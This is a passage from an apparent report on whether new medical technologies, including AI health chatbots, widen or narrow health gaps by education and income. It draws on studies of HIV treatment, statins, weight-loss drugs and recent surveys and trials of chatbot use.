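Educated people might simply be diagnosed earlier, while their illnesses are still mild. To check this, Goldman and Lakdawalla compared people whose health did and did not limit their ability to work. The education gap at ages 25 to 34 was again much larger in the less healthy group, at 30.2 points against 8.1.

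They also used people's birthdays to separate the effect of schooling from that of ability. American children born early in the year tended to get slightly less schooling, because they had completed less of it when they reached the legal leaving age. Using this method, they found that an extra year of schooling raised the chance of good health by 7.2 percentage points among the chronically ill and by 2.2 points among everyone else.

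But the education gap may be narrower among healthy young people simply because so many of them report good health. If 88% of those without a high school diploma say their health is good, graduates can be at most 12 points ahead. Chronically ill people report good health less often, which leaves room for a wider gap whether or not educated patients make better use of doctors.

Untreatable illness should have the opposite effect, since neither money nor effort can do much about it. It is hard to say which illnesses are untreatable, so Goldman and Lakdawalla looked at people over 80 who died within a year of being surveyed. Among survivors, people who had gone to college were 15 percentage points more likely to report good health than people who had not finished high school. Among the 2,085 who died, the difference was 9 points. For high school graduates, the advantage was 8 points among survivors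 and 4 among those who died. The gaps were 40 to 50% smaller in the last year of life, though the estimates are rough because there were so few deaths. The results fit the Belgian finding that pancreatic cancer kills men with high and low education at almost the same rate.

### Blood-pressure drugs in Framingham

Goldman and Lakdawalla also studied two medical breakthroughs, one that made treatment simpler and one that didn't. The first was a set of new drugs for high blood pressure. Before then, doctors had mostly told patients to diet, exercise and control their weight. After the FDA approved the beta-blocker propranolol for the condition in 1976, patients could control their blood pressure with two pills in the morning.

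The Framingham Heart Study had followed 5,209 white residents of a Massachusetts town since 1948, examining them every two years. Goldman and Lakdawalla compared participants who were aged 59 to 69 in 1966, followed to 1972, with those who were the same age in 1980, followed to 1986. The share with hypertensive cardiovascular disease, which means high blood pressure with an enlarged heart, fell from 34.5% in the first group to 25.9% in the second.

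The table shows, in percentage points, how much more common the disease was among people who had never attended high school than among people with more education.

| Compared with people who | 1966–72 | 1980–86 | Clear change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attended high school but did not finish | 10 | −1 | Yes |
| Finished high school | 11 | 3 | Yes |
| Went to college | 11 | 8 | No |

The least educated caught up with the middle groups, but the gap between the top and bottom narrowed so little that the change could be due to chance. The gap in high blood pressure itself did not clearly narrow either. Goldman and Lakdawalla point out that the study counted patients as having high blood pressure even when drugs controlled it, so the heart disease figures are the better test.

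Gaps in lung problems and high blood sugar, for which there was no comparable breakthrough, stayed the same or widened, which strengthens their case. So does the fall in the share of people who had never attended high school, from 31.5% to 16.5%, because it probably left a more disadvantaged group, which should have widened the gap. Later blood-pressure drugs also fit the theory, since *Socioeconomic Differences in the Adoption of New Medical Technologies* (Goldman and Smith, 2005) found no sign that they spread faster among any education group.

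### HIV combination therapy

The second breakthrough was HAART, a drug combination for HIV that required patients to follow a complicated schedule closely. Goldman and Lakdawalla used a national survey that interviewed HIV patients three times between January 1996 and January 1998. Over the three rounds, the share of patients on HAART rose from 24% to 61%.

By the last round, 68% of college graduates with AIDS had used HAART, against 55% of high school dropouts with AIDS. In the previous week, 67% of graduates had followed their prescriptions every day, compared with 54% of dropouts. If these adherence rates also applied to HAART users, about 46% of the graduates and 30% of the dropouts had both started the treatment and kept to it.

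The patients' immune systems showed a similar divide. HIV destroys CD4 cells, so doctors count them to see how far the disease has progressed. In the first round, dropouts had 19 fewer per cubic millimetre of blood than people who had gone to college, which could easily be chance. They had 67 fewer in the second round and 55 fewer in the third. Adjusting for income and insurance hardly changed the trend, so price doesn't explain it well. But the widening was only just large enough to rule out chance, and there was no clear gap in any round between high school graduates and people who had gone to college.

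In Hamilton and colleagues' data, which run to 2003, men without degrees were using the HIV treatment HAART at 58% of their check-ups after it came out, compared with 66% for graduates. The men without degrees started about five months later, but the two groups' rates of use had converged by the end of the period. Hamilton and colleagues attribute much of the difference to side effects that interfere with physical work, rather than to the complicated schedule.

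Their figures also make it harder to say that HAART widened the health gap. The average CD4 count rose by 108 among men without degrees and by 98 among graduates. These averages exclude men who had died, and men without degrees died more often, so the comparison may overstate their gain. But the death rates don't show a simple widening either. The chance of dying within six months fell from 9% to 2% for men without degrees and from 6% to 1% for graduates. The absolute gap shrank from three percentage points to one, while the ratio rose from 1.5 to about 2.

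Goldman and Lakdawalla accept that two cases can't settle the question. The breakthroughs differed in much more than the effort they required. One case covers older white people in a single town, and the other HIV patients across the United States.

Timing is perhaps the biggest problem. Goldman and Lakdawalla measured the effect of HAART within about two years of its arrival, but the effect of beta-blockers four to ten years after the FDA approved propranolol for high blood pressure. If educated people get every new drug first and others catch up later, the HIV gap would look wide and the blood-pressure gap narrow even if both treatments were equally simple.

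### When HIV treatment became simpler

HIV is a better test because its treatment later became much easier. In *Educational attainment and chronic HIV treatment adherence in southern and eastern Africa*, Chamberlin (2026) studied 12,198 people who had started treatment in seven countries, including Malawi, Uganda and Zambia. The surveys began between 2015 and 2017, when the drugs were free and most patients needed only one pill a day. Blood tests showed whether treatment was keeping the virus down, so she did not have to rely on patients' own accounts of how well they took their pills.

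Education made no detectable difference to whether patients had the virus under control. Each extra year of schooling multiplied the odds by 1.00, with a plausible range of 0.98 to 1.03. Wealth and employment made no clear difference either. About 14% of patients did not have the virus under control, so a gap could have appeared.

This is what the theory predicts for a treatment that requires little money or effort, but Chamberlin offers other explanations. Many schools in these countries teach little, and even people with more schooling often can't find steady jobs. Health workers and relatives also help patients keep to their treatment. She had no comparison group on a complicated regimen, so she can't say how much the single daily pill contributed.

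Social position may matter more in HIV treatment. *Influence of Material Deprivation on Clinical Outcomes Among People Living with HIV* (Papageorgiou, Davies and colleagues, 2021) cites an earlier review by Burch and colleagues, which found that treatment tended to work less well for patients of lower socioeconomic status. That review counted education as only one part of status, alongside factors such as neighbourhood and health insurance, so its result can't be attributed to education alone.

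*Cabotegravir plus Rilpivirine for Persons with HIV and Adherence Challenges* (2026), an American trial, tested a treatment that demands less of the patient. It enrolled 453 people who had struggled to keep to their pills and first gave them up to 24 weeks of support, including payments for meeting targets. The researchers then randomly assigned 306 people who had got the virus under control either to continue with pills or to switch to monthly injections. Within 48 weeks, treatment had failed for 41.2% of those on pills and 22.8% of those on injections. Side effects and other medical problems were about equally common in the two groups.

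The trial shows that removing the daily effort of taking pills can help people who struggle with it, at least once they have the virus under control, but not whether the injections narrow the education gap. Suppose that 30% of less educated patients and 15% of more educated ones struggle with pills, and that treatment fails only among them, at the trial's rates. Switching everyone who struggles to injections would cut failures from 12.4% to 6.8% among less educated patients and from 6.2% to 3.4% among more educated ones. The absolute gap would nearly halve, but the ratio would stay at 2. By contrast, the simpler treatment in Goldman and Lakdawalla's model lowered the ratio and could widen the absolute gap. The effect of saving effort on either measure therefore depends on who was struggling and how much everyone else gains.

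### Sorting technologies by the effort they demand

Public health researchers Garrott, Ogilvie and colleagues (2024) describe these demands in more detail in *Development and application of the Demands for Population Health Interventions (Depth) framework*. They ask whether people have to change their routine to encounter a health measure, and whether they have to do anything with it to benefit. An English campaign urged people to get off the bus a stop early, but to benefit they had to notice the advice, remember it and keep acting on it. When a manufacturer puts less salt in its snacks, people benefit by eating the same snacks as before.

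Garrott and colleagues tested their classification system on 31 diet and exercise programmes. Most parts of the programmes made no clear difference to inequality. Parts that tried to change what people knew or believed often widened it, though less often when people encountered them during their normal day. Only three parts seemed to narrow it, including a tax on sugary drinks. The evidence is tentative because the review included no drugs and researchers using the system often disagreed about how to classify a programme.

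### Three uses of AI

A chatbot that answers health questions takes effort to use, because the user has to decide to ask and then act on the answer. In Goldman and Lakdawalla's model, such a chatbot could raise b by making the time people spend on their health more productive. An increase from 0.2 to 0.3 would raise the ratio between the two people's health from 2 to about 2.5, even if the chatbot were free. But the chatbot could also lower b by doing the reading and searching that educated people used to do themselves. The effect on the gap depends on whether a skilled user gets much better answers than someone who types one vague sentence.

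An AI system that manages a treatment without being asked is closer to the once-a-day pill, because it replaces the patient's effort. It could order a diabetic's insulin and book her appointments. Such a system should lower b and narrow the relative gap if everyone has it. If its maker prices it so that only the higher earner can afford it, her health in the model rises from 0.358 to 0.528 while the lower earner's stays at 0.179. The ratio between them grows from 2 to almost 3, and the absolute gap nearly doubles.

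Patients would have almost nothing to do after receiving a one-dose treatment that AI helped to find. The example of the $2 and $1 gains also would not apply, because a rich patient has no use for a second dose. The effect on the gap would depend on who gets a first dose.

Suppose a disease kills 10% of poor people and 5% of rich people, and a single dose prevents death in anyone who gets it. If 90% of the rich and 60% of the poor get the dose, the death rates fall to 0.5% and 4%. The absolute gap narrows from 5 percentage points to 3.5, but the ratio of the poor death rate to the rich one rises from 2 to 8. The ratio would stay at 2 only if 90% of the poor also got the dose. Most of the remaining deaths among the poor would be due to price, missed appointments or regulatory delays, and a simpler treatment would not remove those barriers.

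Companies also choose which kind of technology to develop. Goldman and Lakdawalla suggest that time-saving treatments are more likely to appear for diseases that affect many less educated people, and that treatments that demand patients' time become more profitable to develop as schooling rises. AI developers may face a similar choice. A company that earns most of its money from graduates has more reason to improve the chatbot they already know how to use than to build a system for patients who would never think to open a chatbot.

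## Whether early gaps in new medicines close

Goldman and Lakdawalla may have found a wide education gap in HIV treatment only because they measured it soon after the new drugs arrived. If new medicines reach everyone else soon after they reach the better-off, the early gap matters less, and the same would be true of medicines that AI helps to find.

### The inverse equity hypothesis

Victora, Vaughan and colleagues (2000), in *Explaining trends in inequities*, used studies of child health in Brazil to argue that gaps usually widen before they narrow. Under their inverse equity hypothesis, better-off families at first take up a new health measure and most poor families don't, so gaps widen in who gets it, and then in illness and death. Later, the rich get close to the lowest rates of illness and death that anyone can achieve and have little left to gain, so the gap narrows as poorer families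 get access.

In *Building capacity for health equity analysis in the WHO South-East Asia Region*, Nambiar, Rajbhandary and colleagues (2019) apply the hypothesis to health reforms designed without equity in mind. A government that starts a programme in its poorest villages could avoid the first phase.

Suppose a disease kills 100 of every 10,000 people a year, rich or poor, and a new drug halves the risk. Rich people's use of it follows an S-shaped curve, and poor people's use follows the same curve ten years later.

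| Year | Rich people using it | Poor people using it | Deaths per 10,000 rich | Deaths per 10,000 poor | Ratio of death rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0% | 98 | 100 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 50% | 5% | 75 | 98 | 1.30 |
| 15 | 82% | 18% | 59 | 91 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 95% | 50% | 52 | 75 | 1.43 |
| 30 | 100% | 95% | 50 | 52 | 1.04 |

The gap in deaths between rich and poor widens until year 15 and then almost disappears, in both absolute and relative terms. The relative gap closes only because the drug can't remove all of rich people's risk. If it prevented every death among its users, the relative gap would keep growing, and by year 30 the poor would be about 19 times as likely as the rich to die of the disease. Even then, fewer than 5 in 10,000 poor people would die of it each year.

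### Births in clinics and hospitals

*The Inverse Equity Hypothesis* (Victora, Joseph and colleagues, 2017) tested the idea by comparing how many women in each fifth of the wealth distribution gave birth in a health facility. It used 286 national surveys from 89 low- and middle-income countries, carried out between 1993 and 2015.

The absolute gap was widest in countries where about half of all births took place in a health facility. In countries with a lower share, the richest fifth had pulled ahead of everyone else. In those where the share was 60% or more, the poorest fifth had generally fallen behind everyone else.

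This result is partly arithmetic, since there can be no gap when nobody or everybody uses a service. That would be true even if the rich didn't start using it first. The surveys are weaker evidence on how long catching up takes, because there were only about three per country. Use could also stall halfway in a country, keeping the gap at its widest for decades.

When only the rich use a service, Victora and colleagues recommend that governments remove whatever is stopping most people from using it. Once nearly everyone uses it, they recommend that governments look for the particular groups who are still missing out.

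### Payments to Scottish doctors

One study reports a possible exception. In 2004 the United Kingdom began paying general practices to meet targets in the care of long-term illnesses, such as checking diabetics' eyes or controlling blood pressure. Practices could leave some patients out of the calculation, including those who refused care or did not respond to three invitations, so a practice could earn the maximum score without reaching them.

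In *Incentivised chronic disease management and the inverse equity hypothesis* (2017), Lowrie, McConnachie and colleagues studied 793 Scottish practices with 4.4 million patients between 2010 and 2013. The typical share of patients left out because they refused or did not respond rose from 0.76% to 0.96%. The odds of being left out for this reason were about twice as high in practices serving the most deprived communities as in those serving the least deprived. Lowrie and colleagues concluded that inequality was growing and that the incentive scheme did not fit the inverse equity hypothesis.

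Their data don't fully support that conclusion. The doubled odds are for all three years combined, so they don't show that the gap between rich and poor areas grew. If the ratio stayed at two while the overall rate rose, the absolute gap would have widened slightly, for example from 0.6 to 0.75 percentage points. The typical share of eligible patients who received the recommended care or met the health target stayed at about 83.5%.

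The study also began six years after the payments started. Lowrie and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that the hypothesis held during the scheme's first years. More than 80% of patients were already covered, and at that level, based on the study of births, we would expect a deprived group to lag behind everyone else. The Scottish results are therefore consistent with an unequal start followed by partial catching up. They are a better argument against assuming that the last group will catch up without help.

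### Statins in the United States

Statins, which lower cholesterol, reached patients in the late 1980s. Before then, richer Americans tended to have higher cholesterol than poorer ones. Virginia Chang, who studied the change with Diane Lauderdale, told Fox News that wealthier people could better afford red meat and butter (*Statins creating a social gap in cholesterol levels*).

Chang and Lauderdale compared national health surveys from 1976–1980, 1988–1994 and 1999–2004. Richer Americans had higher cholesterol at first, but by the last survey poorer Americans did. Average cholesterol had fallen in every income group, but twice as much among the wealthy as among the poor. From 1988 on, the richest group was 70% more likely than the poorest to take a statin.

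Chang acknowledged that this doesn't prove statins caused the reversal, because richer people may also have improved their diets faster. The effort barrier is unlikely to explain the difference in statin use, because taking a pill is easier than changing one's diet. Chang thought statins could eventually help poorer people more, since many of them struggle to buy fresh food or find time to exercise. According to Medical Xpress' *Use of statins favors the wealthy, creating new social disparities in cholesterol* (2009), she said the drugs had not yet spread widely across all income groups. She suspected that price was a key reason and expected cheaper generics to help.

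Healio (2017) reports that the average patient's out-of-pocket spending on statins fell from $280 a year in 2002–2003 to $94 in 2012–2013, as more people used generics. Patients' share of the country's total statin spending fell from about 40% to about 20% over the same period.

The American evidence that the gap closed is weaker than the evidence that it existed at the start. A commentary quoted by Healio still called for work to reduce disparities. *Socioeconomic disparities and life's essential 8* (Sunder, Garrow and colleagues, 2026) reports no consistent difference in Americans' cholesterol by income or education between 1999 and 2018. Richer people's advantage may have faded as statins got cheaper, or it may never have been very stable.

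### Statins in England

In England, people in deprived areas ended up using statins more than people in less deprived areas. *Quantifying the Contribution of Statins to the Decline in Population Mean Cholesterol* (Kypridemos, Bandosz and colleagues, 2015) analysed a national survey from 2011–2012. The table shows the share of people aged 55 and over who had taken a statin in the past week.

| | Least deprived fifth of areas | Most deprived fifth of areas |
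|---|---|---|
| Men | 36% | 47% |
| Women | 20% | 34% |

Kypridemos and colleagues estimate that statins caused about a third of the fall in England's average cholesterol since 1991–1992. Among women, statins accounted for 16% of the fall in the least deprived areas and 33% in the most deprived. Among men, they accounted for about a third in both the least and most deprived areas.

Higher use in deprived areas doesn't prove that everyone who needed a statin got one, because heart disease is also more common there. Still, it is the opposite of the American pattern for statins. Kypridemos and colleagues suggest that the National Health Service (NHS) is responsible. They also mention that English clinics had a financial incentive to use a risk score that counts living in a deprived area as a risk factor, which makes doctors more likely to offer statins to patients there.

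Scotland may have closed an early gap in statin treatment. *Factors associated with statin treatment for the primary prevention of cardiovascular disease* cites a study of heart patients in 1998–2001, in which the most deprived had 0.7 times the odds of getting a statin that the least deprived had. By 2006–2008, among people recently diagnosed with diabetes, the most deprived were more likely to get a statin than the least deprived. One possible reason is the payment scheme that Lowrie and colleagues later criticised. But the earlier figure is too imprecise to show that there was a gap, and the two studies covered different kinds of patients.

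Public health care alone doesn't guarantee this result. Kypridemos and colleagues cite research from Sweden and Denmark, which also have tax-funded systems, that found disadvantaged people used statins less than expected given their need.

### Blood-pressure drugs and vaccines

Some new medicines seem to spread without an early gap. In their 2005 study, Goldman and Smith used three American medical surveys to follow two classes of blood-pressure drug, ACE inhibitors and calcium channel blockers, over 25 years. Neither class spread faster among more educated patients, either at first or in the longer run. Goldman and Smith concluded that, at least for high blood pressure, unequal adoption of new drugs is not an important reason for the health gradient.

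Price may explain why statins were different, since Chang noted they typically cost more than blood-pressure drugs. *Cholesterol treatment with statins* also suggests that statins may be unusual. It cites research showing few racial differences in the treatment of high blood pressure, but several studies in which poor and African American patients seemed less likely to get statins. Goldman and Smith sorted people by education, while Chang and Lauderdale sorted them by income, so their results are not perfectly comparable. A drug could reach teachers and bankers equally quickly and still be slow to reach people without insurance.

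Vaccines can spread more evenly because health workers can take them to people. *Analyses of inequalities in RMNCH*, a study of reproductive, maternal, newborn and child health, drew on up to 349 surveys from 113 countries between 1991 and 2016. It uses childhood vaccination as the main example of care delivered in the community, and birth in a clinic or hospital as the main example of care that people have to travel to. These births are the most unequally shared of the services it considers.

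A woman in labour may have to find transport in the middle of the night, but a vaccinator can visit her village on a day arranged in advance. Even so, full vaccination in these surveys requires at least eight doses of four vaccines, so a family can easily miss one. A single-dose vaccine should be easier to distribute equally, especially if it is compulsory, as smallpox vaccination was in Sweden.

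The table sets these cases side by side.

| Medicine | How people got it | Who used it more |
|---|---|---|
| Statins, United States, 1988–2004 | On prescription, at a high price before generics | Richer people |
| Statins, England, 2011–2012 | Mostly on prescription through the NHS, with payments to practices | People in deprived areas |
| ACE inhibitors and calcium channel blockers, United States, 25 years to about 2005 | On prescription, typically for less than a statin | No education group |
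| Smallpox vaccine, Sweden, from 1816 | By law | Little difference between classes |

Rich Americans and deprived English people were the heavier users of statins, likely because the two countries differed in who paid for the pill and whether doctors had a reason to look for poorer patients. Ease of use can't explain the difference, because the pill was equally easy to take in both countries. But ease of use still matters once people have a medicine, as the change from complicated HIV treatment to a single daily pill suggests.

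### Weight-loss drugs in Denmark

The new weight-loss drugs are easy to use but expensive. Semaglutide, sold for weight loss as Wegovy, is one of the GLP-1 drugs, which imitate a gut hormone that helps control appetite and blood sugar. In trials, it reduced people's weight by up to 15% on average. Because it reduces hunger, people need less willpower to diet.

It doesn't replace all of it. *Pharmacological Privilege* (Brennan-Davies and Lakey, 2025) warns that people on these drugs also lose muscle, and need exercise and plenty of protein to limit the loss. Both are harder to manage on a low income.

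Hasselbalch, Andrea and colleagues (2025), in *Association between socioeconomic factors and semaglutide use for weight loss*, examined the records of 4.5 million Danish adults without diabetes. In 2023, 1.3% of people in the poorest quarter by household income collected at least one prescription of semaglutide for weight loss. The share was 1.9% in the second quarter, 2.7% in the third and 3.6% in the richest. After adjusting for age, sex, education, immigration status and other illnesses, the odds were still about twice as high in the richest quarter as in the poorest.

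The poorest quarter had lower use despite greater need. In a separate sample of 36,391 people, 26% of the poorest quarter were obese, compared with 13% of the richest. Dividing the rate of use by the rate of obesity gives about 5 users for every 100 obese people in the poorest quarter (1.3 ÷ 26) and 28 in the richest (3.6 ÷ 13).

These ratios are rough. The obesity figures come from different people, whom researchers in Copenhagen weighed and measured between 2014 and 2019. That sample included nearly three times as many people from the richest quarter as from the poorest. Some users were not obese, since doctors can also prescribe the drug to overweight people with a related illness, and some people may take it to improve their appearance. People who collected only one prescription also count as users.

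But these problems would have to be very large to explain the whole difference. Even if half the users in the richest quarter were not obese and every user in the poorest quarter was, there would still be 14 obese users per 100 obese people in the richest quarter and 5 in the poorest. A Danish study of statins, *Is the high-risk strategy to prevent cardiovascular disease equitable?*, used a more careful method, weighting each group's statin use by how often its members had heart attacks. Researchers could similarly weight semaglutide use by the illnesses that obesity causes.

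Price is the most likely reason for the gap. Danes pay for most medicines outside hospital only up to a yearly limit of about €600, but Wegovy did not count towards that limit. The maintenance dose cost about €80 a week, or €4,160 a year. That was about 16% of disposable income, adjusted for family size, for someone at the top of the poorest quarter and about 9% for someone at the bottom of the richest quarter.

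Denmark's public system helps pay for GLP-1 drugs when they treat diabetes. Hasselbalch and colleagues cite a study in which 11.4% of Danish diabetics in the highest income group and 9.5% in the lowest used them. The richest diabetics were 1.2 times as likely as the poorest to use the drugs, compared with 2.8 times for weight loss. Public payment seems to remove most, but not all, of the gap.

Education doesn't explain the gap well either. At every income level, the most educated Danes were less likely than others to use semaglutide for weight loss. They may have needed it less, but if knowledge or persistence were the main barrier, one would expect them to use it more.

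The first phase of the inverse equity hypothesis was clearly under way. The share of adults collecting a prescription rose from 0.9% to 1.9% between the first and last quarters of 2023. It rose in every group, but most among women in the richest 25%, from 1.9% to 4.1%. In January 2024 Denmark's largest private health insurer stopped helping its members pay for the drug because it cost too much.

### Why England is rationing them

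The NHS got statins to people in deprived areas, but it is finding the weight-loss drugs much harder to provide. Brennan-Davies and Lakey report that official guidance recommends one of these drugs, tirzepatide, for an estimated 3.4 million people. The first stage of the rollout covers fewer than 250,000 of them, or about 7%. To qualify, patients need at least four related illnesses and a body mass index above 40, which is more than about 116 kilograms for a person 1.70 metres tall.

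People who don't qualify for the drugs on the NHS can buy them privately, but only if they can afford them. The NHS also limits treatment for obesity to two years, and people tend to regain weight when they stop. A public system can spare patients the price of a drug, but if it has to pay a high price itself, it may treat only a small part of the population.

### American coverage in 2026

On 1 July 2026, Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, began covering GLP-1 drugs for obesity. The same day, Massachusetts stopped covering them for obesity under Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes. Fatima Cody Stanford, an obesity specialist in Boston, said that about a third of her patients were on Medicare and about a third on Medicaid (Center for Health Journalism, *This breakthrough obesity drug is creating a big new health disparity*,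 2026). Her Medicaid patients who took the drugs only to lose weight would have to switch to older, less effective ones.

Eligible Medicare patients pay $50 a month under a scheme that ends in December 2027. Without it, a patient or health plan may pay $350 to $1,000 a month. Patients also need prior approval, which Stanford pointed out the government had not made easy to get. The scheme lowers the price, but the paperwork is still a barrier, and educated patients and large hospitals can handle it better than a busy local clinic can.

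Medicaid coverage of GLP-1 drugs for obesity depends on the state. The journalist Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *‘Game-changer’ GLP-1s could fix America’s obesity crisis* that only 13 states covered them in early 2026. California, New Hampshire, Pennsylvania and South Carolina had just dropped coverage. Pennsylvania's spending on GLP-1 drugs had risen from $233 million in 2022 to an estimated $1.3 billion in 2025. In May 2026 the federal government started BALANCE, a voluntary scheme to negotiate lower prices for Medicaid. States can join until 1 January 2027.

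The savings from better health come too slowly to help with these budgets. Lichtenberg cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate that broad Medicare coverage of the drugs would cost about $5,600 per user in 2026 and save about $50 per user through improved health.

Novo Nordisk, which makes Wegovy, has announced that it will halve the drug's list price to $675 a month in January 2027. The cut may help patients who pay the list price, but it may help insurers much less because analysts expect the company to reduce their rebates. Competition is also limited, as Novo Nordisk and Eli Lilly control more than 90% of the premium market for such drugs. Patents on semaglutide, Wegovy's active ingredient, have begun to expire sooner in other countries than in the United States, and those in China, India and Canada are expected to expire as early as 2026. Poorer patients there may get cheap versions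 before poorer Americans do.

Prescription rates in the United States are lower in poorer neighbourhoods, according to the Center for Health Journalism. The clearest national figures are for diabetes, a use Medicare already covered. In *Socioeconomic Factors and Initiation of Semaglutide or Tirzepatide Among Medicare Beneficiaries*, Decker, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) studied 13.9 million patients aged 65 and over with type 2 diabetes, of whom 4.8% started one of the two drugs in 2023. People also on Medicaid had 10% lower odds of starting either drug, after adjusting for other differences.

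That gap is much smaller than the one in Danish weight-loss treatment, which again suggests that much of the gap in access is due to insurance. But Black patients' odds of starting the drugs were 28% lower than white patients'. Something besides insurance was keeping them from treatment, perhaps that doctors were less likely to offer it.

The Medicaid cuts also show a weakness in the inverse equity hypothesis. According to the hypothesis, access to a new medicine only grows, quickly for the rich and slowly for the poor. But patients in Massachusetts had GLP-1 drugs and then lost them. The drugs' benefits last only as long as people take them, so a gap that had begun to close can open again.

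### What a ten-year wait costs

Even a gap that closes completely leaves permanent losses. In the example at the start of this section, the drug prevents 50 deaths a year per 10,000 people once everyone takes it. Poor people follow the same path as rich people ten years later, so they miss ten years of that benefit. That causes about 500 extra deaths per 10,000 poor people over the whole period, if the population stays the same size. In year 30 the two groups' death rates are almost equal, so a researcher who looked only at that year would miss those deaths.

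For weight-loss drugs, Lichtenberg cites the SELECT trial, in which semaglutide cut major events such as heart attacks and strokes by 20% among overweight and obese people without diabetes. Suppose that 30 of every 1,000 people in a high-risk group would have such an event each year without the drug. Treatment would prevent six of these a year, so a ten-year wait would lead to about 60 more events per 1,000 people. In a healthier group with five events a year per 1,000 people, the same wait would lead to about ten more.

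The second figure is less certain, because the people in SELECT already had cardiovascular disease, and the drug might help healthier people less. Both figures depend on people taking the drug for ten years and on it working equally well throughout. They leave out its side effects and its other benefits, such as a lower risk of diabetes.

Older people lose most from waiting for prices to fall. A 30-year-old who gets a cheap version of an obesity drug at 40 may still avoid most of the harm that obesity would have done to her heart. A 68-year-old may have a stroke before the price falls, and getting the drug later won't undo it. Prices may also take more than ten years to fall. Statins arrived in the late 1980s, and some 15 years later American patients were still paying an average of $280 a year for them.

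New medicines also keep arriving. If one important drug appears every ten years and each takes ten years longer to reach the poor than the rich, the poor are always one drug behind, even though every gap closes. If AI helped scientists produce such a drug every two years and the delay stayed the same, the poor would be five drugs behind. They would still be healthier than they are now, but each new drug would have to reach them within two years of reaching the rich to keep them only one drug behind.

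## Who uses AI for health advice, and whom it helps

A free chatbot can spread faster than a weight-loss drug because people can use it without a prescription or an insurer's approval. About three in ten American adults now ask AI about their health. Whether this narrows health gaps depends on who these people are and how much the advice helps them.

### Who asks

Four recent American surveys give similar totals but measure different things. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* (Raynes and Maese) reports the earliest, which was run by Gallup and the health organisation West Health. The health policy organisation KFF ran one poll in late winter (KFF, 2026) and another in May (KFF, 2026). The latest survey is Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*.

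| Survey | Dates | Adults | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup and West Health | 27 October–22 December 2025 | Over 5,500 | Has used an AI tool or chatbot for health information or advice | 25% |
| KFF, first poll | 24 February–2 March 2026 | 1,343 | Sought physical or mental health advice from AI in the past year | 32% |
| KFF, second poll | 7–31 May 2026 | 2,480 | Uses AI for health advice at least monthly | 29% |
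| Pew | 22–28 June 2026 | 3,488 | Ever uses chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons | 34% |

Pew found that 48% of upper-income adults got health information from chatbots, compared with 33% of middle-income adults and 28% of lower-income adults. The gap by education was about as wide, at 44% of college graduates and 23% of people with no more than a high school education.

KFF's first poll is weak evidence that uninsured people ask AI about their health more than insured people do. Texas 2036, a policy group, reports from the poll that 40% of uninsured people had done so in the past year, compared with 31% of insured people. KFF found no difference by insurance in questions about physical health, but 30% of uninsured people had asked about mental health, compared with 14% of insured people. Age may explain some of that gap, because uninsured Americans tend to be young, and young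 people ask AI about their mental health far more often than older people do. The uninsured are also not the same group as the poor, many of whom have Medicaid. The sample was small, so the nine-point overall gap could be chance. A group of 234 people in the same poll had a margin of error of 8 points.

KFF's second poll is harder to interpret. Its summary says that AI use is more common among people with higher incomes or more education, but its detailed results show that about three in ten people in every income and education group use AI monthly. Any gap in regular use is much smaller than the one Pew found.

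One explanation is that richer people are more likely to have tried a chatbot for health, while poorer people who try one come back more often. This can't be the full explanation, because the share of poorer adults who use one monthly in KFF's survey is about as high as the share who ever use one in Pew's. The wording of the questions probably matters too. Pew asked about chatbots, while KFF asked about "AI tools or chatbots", which some people may take to include the AI summaries above search results.

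Together, the surveys suggest that better-off Americans are at least as likely as poorer ones to ask AI about their health, though poorer Americans seem to do so too.

### A second opinion or the only one

People with different incomes use AI for health for different reasons. Raynes and Maese report that, among people who had used it for health in the past 30 days, 59% used it to research a problem before seeing a doctor and 56% used it to do so afterwards. Only 14% used it because they could not pay for a visit, but that share was 32% in households earning less than $24,000 a year and 2% in those earning $180,000 or more.

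Together with Pew's, these figures suggest that poorer people can be less likely to use AI overall but much more likely to use it in place of care they can't afford. If 28% of lower-income adults use chatbots for health, and 32% of those do so because they can't afford a doctor, then about 9 in every 100 lower-income adults use chatbots for that reason. The same calculation gives about 1 in 100 for upper-income adults. This is only a rough guide, because the two surveys divide people by income differently.

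Suppose a lawyer and an uninsured cleaner both ask a chatbot about a lump. The lawyer sees her doctor the next week, so a wrong answer does her little harm and a right one helps her ask better questions. The cleaner has no appointment and would otherwise get no advice, so a right answer could help her more than it helps the lawyer. A wrong one could also hurt her more, because nobody will correct it.

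AI also replaces some visits that people could have made. In the Gallup survey, 14% of recent users said that AI advice had led them to skip seeing a doctor or other provider in the past 30 days. Gallup estimates that this amounts to 14 million adults, which looks too high. Recent users are a quarter of America's roughly 265 million adults, or about 66 million, and 14% of them would be about 9 million. In KFF's first poll, 42% of those who asked AI about their physical health and 58% of those who asked about their mental health did not follow up with a professional.

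Skipping a doctor's visit can be reasonable, as when a chatbot correctly tells someone that her cold will pass. The surveys can't separate these cases from the dangerous ones. KFF found that 92% of users who asked about physical health were at least somewhat satisfied with the answers, but a patient who is wrongly told not to worry may also be satisfied, at least for a while.

### How a correct diagnosis got lost

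An Oxford-led team ran a randomised trial to test whether chatbots help ordinary people (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026). The researchers gave 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom imaginary cases from a set of ten, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to name conditions that might be relevant and choose what to do, on a five-step scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Doctors had agreed on the right answers beforehand.

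Three groups used a chatbot running GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the NHS website.

The table shows how often each model named at least one relevant condition when the researchers gave it the whole case, how often it did so while talking to a participant, and how often participants then included one in their answers.

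| Model | Model alone | Model in conversation | Participant's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | Below 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | Below 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | Below 34.5% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. The groups did not clearly differ in how well they chose what to do. About 43% of those choices were right, compared with an average of 56% for the models alone. People in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

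The models' success rate fell from about 95% to 69%, partly because people left out important information. One participant given a gallstones case did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, 16 began with only part of the necessary information.

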